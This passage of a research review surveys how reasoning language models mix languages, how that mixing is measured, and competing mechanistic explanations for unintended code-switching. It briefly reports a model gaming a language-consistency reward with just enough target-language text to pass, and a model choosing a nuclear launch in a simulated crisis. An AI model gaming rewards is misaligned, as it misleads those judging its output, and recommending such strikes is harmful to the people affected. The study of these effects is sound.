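The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on logic puzzles in Hindi. The lens showed mostly Latin script in the hidden layers, with Hindi script appearing only near the end. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in the hidden layers and the traces. For Hindi and Arabic prompts in three models, the correlations between Latin script in the hidden layers and in the traces were 0.72 to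 0.996. But the puzzles had only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly.

When a model reasons in Chinese, its internal states can also resemble those for English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how much of the reasoning happens before the model writes it down. It compares models reasoning in English, Chinese and nine other languages, and finds that the internal states for Chinese were among the closest to the English ones.

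### Answers that form before the model writes them

Liu and colleagues tested models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen 2.5 models on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used 250 school maths problems and a set of much harder competition problems, each in 11 languages. They started every reasoning trace with a few words in the language of the prompt to keep the model from switching to another language.

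They then cut the trace off after a fraction $r$ of its sentences and made the model give a number at once. Let $a(r)$ be the share of problems it gets right at that point, and $g(r)$ the share of those in which the correct answer already appears in the visible text. Their latent reasoning score counts only the correct answers that the model had not yet written:

$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

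If the model gets 60% of problems right halfway through the trace, and the text already contains a quarter of those answers, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Without a trace, the models often got about a fifth of the school problems right at the first attempt in well-represented languages.

| Model and test | English | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, school problems | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
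| 32B, school problems | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 7B, competition problems | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 32B, competition problems | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Scores on competition problems are near zero partly because the models solved few of them. The score cannot exceed the average accuracy over all the cuts, which for the 7B model in English was 0.52 on school problems and 0.10 on competition problems. As a share of that average, the score falls from about 73% on school problems to 30% on competition problems. Early answers are therefore rarer on hard problems, but the drop is smaller than in the raw scores.

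The score also counts some reasoning as hidden when it is mostly written in the trace. Suppose the question is how many rolls a baker has if he fills 12 boxes with 6 rolls each and has 8 left over. Once the trace contains "12 × 6 = 72", the model only has to add 8 to reach the answer, 80, which is not yet in the text. Answers given with no trace avoid this problem, but the model might have memorised them.

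To test whether models had memorized the answers, Liu and colleagues took school problems that a model had solved without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each. Again without a trace, the 32B model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts for 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones, though about a tenth of the edits had not changed the correct answer. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the model solved 81% of the English versions and 83% of the Swahili ones. Memory therefore explains some of the early answers, but the model seems to compute many of them.

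A low score does not always mean less hidden computation. Nemotron-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 0.11 on the English school problems, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary instruction-following model built on the same base. Nemotron often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and then kept checking it, so the score counted few of its answers as hidden.

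### How English the hidden pathway is

Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning follows an "English-centered" pathway. They first used the lens to track how the correct answer's rank rose from layer to layer. Within each model, it rose in a very similar way for all 11 languages. This is good evidence of a shared process but little evidence that the process is centered on English, because the answers were numerals, which looked the same in every language.

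As evidence for English, they used cosine similarity to compare the model's internal state at the last token of each shortened trace with its state at the same stage of the English trace. Well-represented languages, including Chinese and Russian, were closest to English, while Japanese and Telugu were further away. German states were almost as close to English on problems the model got wrong as on those it got right, so the similarity does not depend on reaching the same correct answer. In Thai, the similarity was clearly higher on problems the model had solved.

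However, cosine similarity is symmetric, so a high similarity between Chinese and English reasoning states can't establish which language, if either, is central. Showing that English is the centre would require showing that Spanish or Chinese fits worse in the same role. The researchers compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the others, but that average may be lower than the similarity to Spanish alone because it includes languages the models handle badly, such as Swahili and Telugu. The work on expert routing had the same problem, since its plots looked much the same with French or Chinese as the reference. Liu and colleagues' results fit a pathway shared by well-represented languages about as well as one specific to English.

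*When Less Language is More* (2025) tested whether the hidden computation needs language-specific information by removing language-specific components from the middle layers and restoring them in higher layers. This improved multilingual reasoning in several models, including ones trained to write long reasoning traces. The models therefore seem to reason at least as well when their middle layers carry a weaker signal of the text's language, although the remaining representations could still be biased towards English.

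In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) report results that at first seem to contradict a shared pathway. They gave Qwen3-8B English questions and made it reason in 15 languages by starting each trace with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". They then averaged the hidden states over all reasoning tokens and questions to get one vector per language at each layer. The languages occupied separate regions at every depth shown, including the middle layers. Chinese, French, Spanish and German were closer to English than Hebrew, Bulgarian and Tagalog were.

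These separate regions are compatible with shared meaning because the states are averaged. If each state is a concept part plus a language part, $z_C + z_\ell$, the average concept part is much the same for every language, because the questions are the same. The averages therefore differ mainly in $z_\ell$, and they would form separate regions even if every concept were perfectly shared. The map is good evidence that a language signal persists through the middle layers while the model reasons, but it cannot show whether the model reasons differently in Hebrew.

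### What the written language changes

Xu and Zhang also found that the language of the trace affects the final answer. They asked 100 open-ended questions 15 times each and made the model answer in English, whatever language it had reasoned in. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, 28.6% of its answers to a question were distinct in substance. The average for other languages was 36.0%, ranging from 29.0% for Chinese to 41.3% for Hebrew. Languages further from English on the map generally gave more varied answers.

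A model that is weaker in a language could also give more varied answers because its answers are more erratic. This is unlikely to fully explain the variety in Qwen3-8B, where quality ratings fell by only about one point out of 100. But in a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, reasoning in Hebrew gave some of the most varied answers and lowered quality from 95.8 to 89.2.

The language in which a model writes its reasoning can also affect its decisions, even if its middle layers share concepts across languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put a Claude Sonnet model in a simulated nuclear crisis. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Changing only the prompt to Japanese lowered the rate from 93% to 80%.

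### Which training stage brings mixing

Reasoning models often change language partway through a trace. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) counts how often this happens at different stages of training, using 500 maths problems in Chinese and English. The count excludes formulas, which look the same in both languages.

| Model | Last main stage of training | Chinese problems with a switch |
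|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | example answers and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | example answers and human feedback | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 27.1% |

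Li and colleagues identify reinforcement learning on checkable answers as the critical training stage for language switching. It rewards a correct final answer and usually doesn't constrain the language of the reasoning, whereas training on example answers and human feedback favours text in one language. Even QwQ-32B-Preview reasoned mostly in Chinese on Chinese problems. It switched languages about seven times per problem, but only 4.3% of its tokens were in English. On English problems, it switched in only 0.6% of cases.

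The models also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison is not a clean test, and Li and colleagues call the claim preliminary. One result is evidence against it. DeepSeek-R1 was rewarded for keeping to one language and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not, yet R1-Zero mixed languages less. DeepSeek had reported the reverse, and Li and colleagues suspect the results differ because their test always chose the most probable token.

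Their better evidence comes from copies of one small model saved during reinforcement learning. The model mixed languages more as training went on, and its mixed responses did better than its unmixed responses to the same problem. The training method compares responses to the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so it would also reinforce mixing.

Models can learn to mix languages through imitation as well as through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that models mixed languages more after training on DeepSeek-R1's output. The entropy of the languages in Llama 3.3 70B's reasoning, for example, rose from 0.07 to 0.23. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the mixing may still have originated in that training.

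### What happens when researchers suppress mixing

Some language switches have an obvious use. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes wrote the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The word is a single token with a precise meaning, while the usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms and stock phrases such as "wait a minute". When it was stuck, it switched entirely to English, but often still failed to solve the problem.

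To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while the model worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. But on fill-in problems from China's college entrance exam, blocking English improved accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on such problems, which are common in Chinese training text, and that its tendency to switch to English lowers its accuracy on them.

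Blocking words could itself reduce performance, since it forces the model away from its most probable next token at many points. The researchers mention that the constraint may have this effect. A useful control would block equally probable Chinese words equally often.

They also generated solutions with and without a language switch at a given position, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether switching there would help. Using the classifier to choose where to allow or force a switch raised accuracy by 1.62 points on the first set of problems and 2.92 on the exam problems. Across five random splits of the data, the standard deviations were 1.01 and 2.12, so the gains are promising but uncertain.

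Wang and colleagues controlled the script of the reasoning instead. For Hindi logic puzzles, allowing only Latin script raised accuracy by 44–115%, depending on the model. Latin or Chinese script also helped with Arabic and Japanese puzzles, and reasoning in the language's own script gave the worst results. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one. The gain therefore seems to come from switching to a language the model reasons well in, and mixing languages seems to add little. The method cannot separate French from English, because a model restricted to Latin script can write either.

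Models sometimes make this move even when told not to. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, instructed models to reason and answer in the language of the question, on maths problems of increasing difficulty. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at the two lowest levels:

| Language | Reasoning in the requested language | Correct answers |
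|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |

The two levels use different problems, so this is not a controlled test of switching languages. But accuracy should have fallen as the problems became harder, so the 31-point rise in Swahili is hard to explain unless switching helped.

### The CORE corpus

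Most of these experiments cover only a few models or languages. For *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected CORE, a corpus of about 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models, with prompts from seven datasets in 18 languages. The dominant language of the mixed traces was usually English, but for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts it was often Chinese. The models often switched languages to translate or quote part of the question. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) had found a similar "quote-and-think" pattern in a model called s1, which quotes phrases from the question and reasons about them in English. In CORE, semantically accurate switching was associated with more correct answers, while fluent switching, which can still use the wrong terms, was associated with fewer.

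Lin and Jurgens then examined 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages. They measured how evenly a trace uses its languages and how often it switches between them:

$$M = \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}{(N-1)\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad I = \frac{\text{changes of language between neighbouring tokens}}{n-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens in language $i$, $N$ is the number of languages and $n$ is the number of tokens. A trace of 50 Hindi tokens followed by 50 English tokens has $M = 1$ and $I = 1/99$. If the two languages alternated at every token, $M$ would still be 1, but $I$ would rise to 1.

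Correct answers were more common when $M$ was high and $I$ was low, meaning that traces had long stretches in more than one language. In the original corpus, however, the frequency of switching had no significant effect. The dominant language had a larger effect in the fine-tuned models. Traces mainly in English had 1.54 times the odds of a correct answer of traces mainly in the prompt's language. If traces mainly in the prompt's language were right half the time, those mainly in English would be right about 61% of the time. The analysis adjusts for differences between models and questions, but the result is still a correlation, and a model may switch differently when it already understands the problem.

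### When switching is a fault

These results are evidence against treating all language mixing as an error. Switching languages in a reasoning trace can give the model a more precise term or let it work in a language it handles better. Training that forbids every switch may therefore remove useful ones. *LANG* (2026) reports that prompting a small Qwen model to reason in the language of the question raised its consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered its accuracy by 11.3%.

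However, models don't always need to reason in English. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) took two small models that reasoned only in English and trained them to reason entirely in German, French, Italian or Spanish, first on translated traces and then with reinforcement learning. In German and Italian, the models' average scores on six tests matched or exceeded their earlier scores, and one model's Italian score rose from 64.9 to 70.2. Results were worse in French and Spanish, and the other model's Spanish score fell from 69.9 to 57.6. The successes might partly reflect the extra training, since the researchers did not put an English version through the same two stages. Still, at least for some languages, how much performance a model loses by switching from English seems to depend on how much it has been trained to reason in the new language.

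Whether a language switch is a fault also depends on what the user needs. Someone who only wants a correct answer in Bengali may not mind if the reasoning is in English. A student who wants to follow each step in Bengali will mind, as will anyone who has to check the reasoning and doesn't read English. A final answer in the wrong language is a fault even when it is correct. In Shafique and Marchisio's Bengali test, the share of final answers in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5% as accuracy rose.

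Rewarding language consistency can help, but a crude measure may miss language mixing. *AdaMame* (2026) points out that if the score is based only on the most likely language of the whole text, a trace can mix languages heavily and still score perfectly. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that a model trained with such a reward often wrote poor reasoning full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the requested language to pass the check.

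## Mixed-language output as a competition between meaning and language control

### Which switches are errors

Switching languages in a reasoning trace can be useful, but a stray English word in a French answer rarely is. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* defines unintended code-switching as unnecessary alternation between languages while a model generates text. "Unnecessary" matters here, because people who speak two languages often mix them on purpose, and a model sometimes has to do the same. Suppose a user writes in French:

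| What the model writes | Type of case |
|---|---|
| "Ta maison est vraiment big." | unintended code-switching |
| "On se voit ce week-end." | a borrowed word that is now French |
| "En anglais, « grand » se dit *big*." | a switch that the content requires |
| a mix of French and English, because the user asked for a text between bilingual friends | deliberate code-switching |
| a reply entirely in English | the wrong language throughout |

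*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses "language confusion" for both the first case and the last, but the two often have different causes. A model that answers entirely in English may have misjudged which language the user wanted and then used English consistently.

*OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found many such misjudgements. The researchers gave five models English questions that contained a few Korean nouns. Native speakers had agreed that the answers should be in English, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro answered in English less than a quarter of the time. The models tended to use the language of the prompt's last word, whatever its role in the sentence. When the prompt named a language, all five almost always used it. When the models had to choose a language before answering, on average over 92% of their answers were in the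 chosen language. So the models could control their output language but often chose the wrong one, and an account of how language control fails partway through a reply doesn't need to explain these errors.

### Measuring errors in words, lines and whole responses

Marchisio and colleagues built a benchmark for 15 languages. In some prompts the user writes in the language they want back, and in others an English instruction asks for another language. The researchers check each response line by line, then look for stray words in the responses that pass. If $R$ is the set of all responses, $E_L$ the set with a line in the wrong language and $E_W$ the set with a stray word, the line-level and word-level pass rates are

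$$\mathrm{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \mathrm{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\mathrm{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{LPR} \times \mathrm{WPR}}{\mathrm{LPR} + \mathrm{WPR}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in flawless Arabic, its LPR is 1% and its WPR is 100%, because WPR covers only the Arabic reply. The overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, is 2%.

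An automatic language identifier checks the lines, but it is unreliable for single words, so the word check uses simpler rules. For languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic and Korean, it looks for English dictionary words. It skips capitalised words so that names and acronyms, such as "AI" in a Japanese sentence, do not count as errors. This rule would miss a Russian word in a Korean sentence. For languages in Latin script, the check looks only for characters from other scripts, so it would miss the English word in "Ta maison est vraiment big".

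Oh and colleagues identify the language of each sentence and score the whole response by the majority, so a mostly Korean reply passes even if its last sentence is in Japanese. They count such intrusions separately.

*Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a response as confused if it contains even one character from an unintended script. On a translation benchmark, GPT-5-Chat put stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of its responses and stray Latin letters in 0.67%. The figures were 0.00% and 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 2.27% and 5.07% for the largest Qwen3 model. Longer responses are more likely to be counted as confused. If each word has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a stray character, about 18% of 200-word responses will contain at least one.

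### Recent cases

In one of Oh and colleagues' examples, OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was asked in Korean about Liberation Day. It replied in Korean but wrote "colonialism" in Russian letters with a Korean syllable in the middle. The word still sounded roughly right and had the right meaning. In another example, Qwen 2.5 explained the past tense in Korean, but its last point turned into garbled Chinese.

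Such intrusions became more common with training after the pretraining stage. For Korean prompts containing some English, the researchers counted replies with characters from a third script, leaving out Chinese because Korean sometimes uses it:

| Training stage | OLMo 3 and 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 and QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| pretraining only | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| example answers | 1.88% | – |
| plus training on preferences | 7.77% | 2.00% |
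| reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 10.25% | 9.42% |

Marchisio and colleagues found that base models, which have had only pretraining, were more prone to language confusion. The two results can both be right, because Marchisio and colleagues mostly measured whole lines in the wrong language, while Oh and colleagues counted stray characters. Russian was the most common unintended language in both model families.

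Users also report such errors in commercial products. El País's *Alerta por fallos recurrentes en ChatGPT* describes complaints that ChatGPT inserted Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Russian text into conversations with people who had never used those languages with it.

Mixed-language output alone does not show what caused it, and the fault may lie outside the model. In August and September 2025, some Claude models occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts. A user might have seen the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to a server misconfiguration, introduced on 25 August, that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Anthropic fixed the problem by rolling back the change on 2 September. Claude's language errors could look like OLMo's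 to a user, but only OLMo's preserved the intended meaning.

### The competition account

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, an ICML 2026 paper, offers an explanation for slips that arise inside the model. According to its lay summary, two processes interact when a model writes in many languages. One keeps the output in the target language, and the other carries the response's meaning, regardless of language. Slips tend to happen when the meaning process becomes too strong and undermines language control. The paper reduces slips by fine-tuning a very small number of the neurons that track the intended language, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

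Other researchers focus on different parts of the model. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion* emphasises late layers. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoder features to guide their repair of mixed-language output.

The competition account needs five premises:

1. The model works out what to say in a form largely shared across languages.
2. Partly separate components keep track of the wanted language.
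3. Both affect the scores of the same candidate words.
4. A stronger meaning signal either favours a word in another language over the right one, or makes language control less effective.
5. In ordinary text, the meaning signal sometimes becomes strong enough for this to change the next word.

Good evidence supports the first two premises, at least for common concepts and well-represented languages. The third is hardly in doubt, because a model computes every word's score from the same final state. The account depends on the fourth and fifth, which do not follow from the others. A model could have shared concepts and separate language neurons, and produce words in the wrong language only because the language neurons sometimes fail.

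### A toy example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any model. Suppose that a French sentence calls for *grand*, and that *big* is the only other candidate. Let $k$ be the strength of the meaning route and $g$ the strength of language control:

$$\text{logit}(\textit{grand}) = 2k + 3g, \qquad \text{logit}(\textit{big}) = 3k$$

The meaning supports both words, but it supports *big* slightly more. Language control supports only *grand*. The probability of *big* is

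$$P(\textit{big}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3g - k}}$$

With language control fixed at $g = 1$:

| Strength of meaning, $k$ | Score of *grand* | Score of *big* | Probability of *big* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 12% |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 73% |

In all three rows, language control is equally strong and the model has the right meaning. *Big* overtakes *grand* because each unit of meaning adds 3 to the score of *big* but only 2 to the score of *grand*.

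If the meaning added 2 to both scores, *grand* would lead by $3g$ whatever the value of $k$. With $g = 1$, *big* would have a probability of 5% at both $k = 1$ and $k = 100$. A meaning signal that favours all languages equally therefore cannot reverse the choice by itself. To reverse it, the signal must either favour a word in another language or weaken language control.

English as the default output is one possible source of such a lean. Zhang and colleagues describe another in the vocabulary. A token's score is the product of three numbers:

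$$\text{logit}_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \, \cos(h, e_i)$$

Here $h$ is the final state and $e_i$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. If two rows have the same positive cosine with $h$, the longer one gets the higher score. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and 4.6% of Latin-script tokens had rows among the longest 5%, compared with 0.1% of tokens in all other scripts. At one position where the model was likely to produce a token in the wrong language, dividing each score by the length of its row removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten.

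Zhang and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because English and Chinese tokens both tend to have long rows and models still confuse the two. It also doesn't explain why OLMo used a Russian word in a Korean sentence, since both scripts belong to the group with short rows. The competition account would require the Russian word for "colonialism" to have some other advantage over the Korean one.

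### Close contests and reversed ones

Models usually choose the next token at random according to its probability, so *big* can appear even when it isn't the most probable token. At $k = 1$ it would come up about once in eight tries. Lowering the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax, shifts probability toward the token with the highest score. This makes slips less likely when that token is the right word and more likely when it isn't. Marchisio and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 in their main tests. In the toy example, this would cut the probability of *big* at $k = 1$ from 12% to 0.1%, but raise it at $k = 4$ from 73% to 97%.

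Both situations seem to occur in real models. Zhang and colleagues examined confusion points in Qwen3-8B, where a token from the wrong language was likely enough for the model to choose it. That token was the most probable 57% of the time, so always choosing the top token would not have prevented those slips. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time, so the model had usually assigned an acceptable candidate slightly too little probability.

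We would expect this if a lean towards another language narrowly outweighed language control. We would also expect it if the meaning were language-neutral, language control briefly failed, and a small default bias towards another language determined the output language. The ranking of the final candidates can't distinguish these explanations.

### Whether normalisation can dilute language control

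A strong meaning signal might also weaken language control indirectly. Most current models rescale the final state to a roughly fixed length before scoring the words. If the meaning part grows, the rescaling shrinks every other part, including the language part.

In the toy example, treat $k$ and $g$ as two perpendicular parts of the final state and rescale the state to length $\sqrt{2}$, so that $(1, 1)$ stays the same:

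$$k' = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,k}{\sqrt{k^2 + g^2}}, \qquad g' = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,g}{\sqrt{k^2 + g^2}}$$

Now remove the lean, so that each unit of meaning adds 2 to both scores. *Grand* leads by $3g'$, and with $g = 1$ before rescaling:

| $k$ before rescaling | Language control after rescaling, $g'$ | Probability of *big* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 40% |

Dilution can therefore cause slips when the model samples its words. But however large $k$ becomes, $g'$ stays above zero and *big* stays below 50%, because rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive number and so cannot change their order. Rescaling has the same effect as raising the temperature. If the meaning leans towards *big* and reverses the order, rescaling brings *big* closer to 50%, and at $k = 4$ it gets 58% instead of 73%.

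Normalisation in earlier layers could disrupt language control more. Models also rescale the input to each layer, and a late feature for French words might activate only if the language signal exceeds some threshold. A strong meaning signal could push the language signal below that threshold, which would reduce $g$. But even if $g$ fell to zero, *grand* and *big* would both score $2k$, so *big* would score higher only if something else favoured it, such as a default towards English.

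Srivastav's random control vectors indirectly test dilution. A random direction in a 2,048-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the language axis, so adding a long vector in that direction lengthens the state but leaves the language signal almost unchanged until the next rescaling shrinks it. These vectors barely changed the language of Qwen's output, so Qwen tolerated some dilution, but they caused some drift in Llama's late layers. The size of the effect depends on the added vector's length relative to the state's, and the experiment did not reproduce the states that precede a natural slip.

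### How to tell competition from weak control

Competition and weak control make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the two signals separately. In the table, each number is the lead of *grand* over *big*, again with invented values:

| Hypothesis | Lead of *grand* | $k=1$, $g=1$ | $k=4$, $g=1$ | $k=1$, $g=2$ | $k=4$, $g=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only language control matters | $3g$ | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
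| The meaning leans towards *big* | $3g - k$ | 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| The meaning weakens language control | $3g/k$ | 3 | 0.75 | 6 | 1.5 |

If only language control matters, a stronger meaning signal doesn't change *grand*'s lead over *big*. If the meaning leans towards *big*, increasing $k$ from 1 to 4 lowers the lead by 3 points at either level of language control. If the meaning weakens control, adding a unit of $g$ raises the lead by 3 points when $k$ is 1 but by only 0.75 when $k$ is 4. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* claims that the meaning process weakens language control, which is closest to the third hypothesis. Weakened control alone never makes the lead negative, so *big* becomes the more likely word only if there is also a default or a lean towards it.

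Schut and colleagues already had most of the tools for such an experiment. They added a topic vector and a language vector to the same model, using the strengths that worked best on five test words (5 for the topic and 10 for the language). To test for competition, researchers could vary the two strengths independently and record the scores of the competing words. The share of replies that switch language would be a poorer measure, because it could make two signals that simply add up look as if one weakened the other. When the competing word's score lead over *big* falls from 5 to 2, the chance of *big* rises only from 1% to 12%, but an equal fall from 2 to −1 raises it from 12% to 73%.

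The topic vector would have to be an average over several languages, since one taken only from English sentences might also push the model towards English. A random vector of equal length would show how much of the effect comes from dilution. The researchers would also have to check that the answer kept its meaning, because a model steered too strongly can produce nonsense in any language.

Steering could show that competition is possible, but not that it causes ordinary slips. To test the cause, researchers would have to measure both signals just before ordinary slips and at similar points where the model did not slip. If competition is the cause, the meaning signal should be unusually strong before a slip, whereas if weak control is the cause, the language signal should drop without any rise in the meaning signal. Researchers would then weaken the meaning signal slightly just before a slip,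 leave language control unchanged, and see whether the model writes the right word in the right language.

### What steering experiments suggest so far

Some experiments have strengthened a meaning signal without changing the output language. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed Spanish antonym pairs with Spanish-to-English translations, so the model could plausibly continue with either task. It then added a vector for "antonym" taken from English prompts. Although the prompt also contained English answers, the model produced the Spanish antonym rather than the English antonym or an English translation. Similarly, when Lindsey and colleagues added synonym features to Claude 3.5 Haiku at six times their normal activity, it still answered in the language of the prompt. These experiments changed the task rather than the strength of an answer the model already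 had, so they don't rule out competition, but they are evidence against the idea that any strong language-neutral signal overrides language control.

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, came closer to the conditions of the competition account. To test whether Gemma-2-9B represents informal language in a shared way across languages, they collected English, Hebrew and Russian words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "sick", and looked for features that were more active on the slang uses. Only nine of the 100 best features in one layer, and ten in another, were common to all three languages. Steering with these shared features changed the formality of the model's writing, even in six languages not used to find them, including Japanese and Amharic.

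If stronger steering of this kind made a model switch to English more often, the shared signal might lean slightly towards English. But strong steering could also dilute or disrupt language control and leave the model with its default language, so the switches alone would not show which explanation is right. Informality is also a matter of style, and if the training text contains more informal English than informal Amharic, the informality features may carry some information about language too.

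Weak language control alone can cause a switch. When Srivastav removed the difference between Chinese and English from Qwen's last layer, the model mostly wrote English, though nothing had strengthened the meaning. Training can also greatly improve control. In Marchisio and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B passed the line check on 46.0% of prompts written in the language the user wanted, while Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the same size, passed on 99.0%. This improvement would be hard to explain if a better grasp of meaning caused slips regardless of how well a model controls its language.

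### What a successful repair can show

Fine-tuning a few language neurons is a useful way to reduce unintended code-switching, but its success is weak evidence for competition. In the toy example with a lean, raising $g$ from 1 to 2 at $k = 4$ cuts the probability of *big* from 73% to 12%, but raising $g$ would also help if the only problem were weak language control. Tamo and colleagues got Qwen to answer in the right language by retraining its last two layers, and their explanation does not involve competition. Zhang and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small separate network to predict which groups of scripts are acceptable for the next token, blocking the others when necessary. On their translation benchmark, this cut the share of a Qwen3 model's responses with stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%, and the share with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 1.0% to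 0.0%.

Changing language neurons while the model runs has been less successful. Xie, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, using instruction-tuned models and prompts that named the target language. The intervention reduced unwanted language by only 0.83% on average, and the results varied between models and tasks. The ICML paper's repair trains the neurons instead of overriding their activity, so this study doesn't test it directly.

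Xie and colleagues also found that the intervention changed the content of the answers as well as their language. If neurons selected for their link to language also carry some meaning, training them could fix the output by strengthening language control, weakening the meaning signal, or both. Researchers would have to measure both signals before and after the training to find out which.

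## Other explanations of mixed-language output

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* traces slips into the wrong language to a meaning signal that overpowers language control. Other researchers offer different explanations. One group found that features for the unwanted language become too active, another that the last layers fail to turn a shared concept into a word of the right language, and a third that the final scores favour certain scripts. Each group also built a repair based on its explanation, and all three work to some extent. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence for any one cause, unless it changes something that only that cause involves.

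### Features of the unwanted language

In *SASFT*, Deng and colleagues gave five models with up to 9 billion parameters about 35,000 prompts in Arabic, Thai, English, French, Vietnamese and Portuguese. None of the prompts called for Chinese, so the researchers counted any response with a Chinese character as a slip. In one example, a model begins an English answer with "LLMs are AI 系统", using the Chinese word for "system". Slips occurred in at most a few per cent of responses, but in all three model families (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3), and most often after Arabic and Thai prompts.

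The researchers then tracked the sparse autoencoder feature most specific to Chinese. They measured its pre-activation, the value before the autoencoder sets negative numbers to zero, because those zeros would hide a rise from, say, −2 to −0.5. On average, the pre-activation rose over the tokens leading up to the first Chinese token.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model predicts the Chinese word from its state at the token just before the slip, so a Chinese feature should be high there whatever caused the slip. A rise several tokens earlier would be more informative. But an average over many responses can rise gradually even if the feature jumps suddenly in each of them, as long as the jumps come at different distances from the slip. The comparison was also with earlier tokens in the same responses. Comparing with similar points in responses without a slip would show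 how often the feature rises and no slip follows.

To test whether the feature affects the output, the researchers went back to the token just before each slip and subtracted a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ at the final layer:

$$x' = x - \lambda d$$

The larger $\lambda$ was, the fewer responses switched to Chinese. Subtracting an English feature had little effect, so the result is specific to the Chinese direction. At the final layer, though, it is close to arithmetic. If we ignore the last rescaling, the edit changes the score of token $i$ to

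$$z_i' = z_i - \lambda\, e_i \cdot d$$

where $e_i$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose a Thai word scores 4 and a Chinese word 4.5, and the products of their rows with $d$ are 0 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 15$, the Chinese word falls to 3 and the Thai word wins. It would win in the same way whatever had given the Chinese word its 4.5.

### Training models to keep those features low

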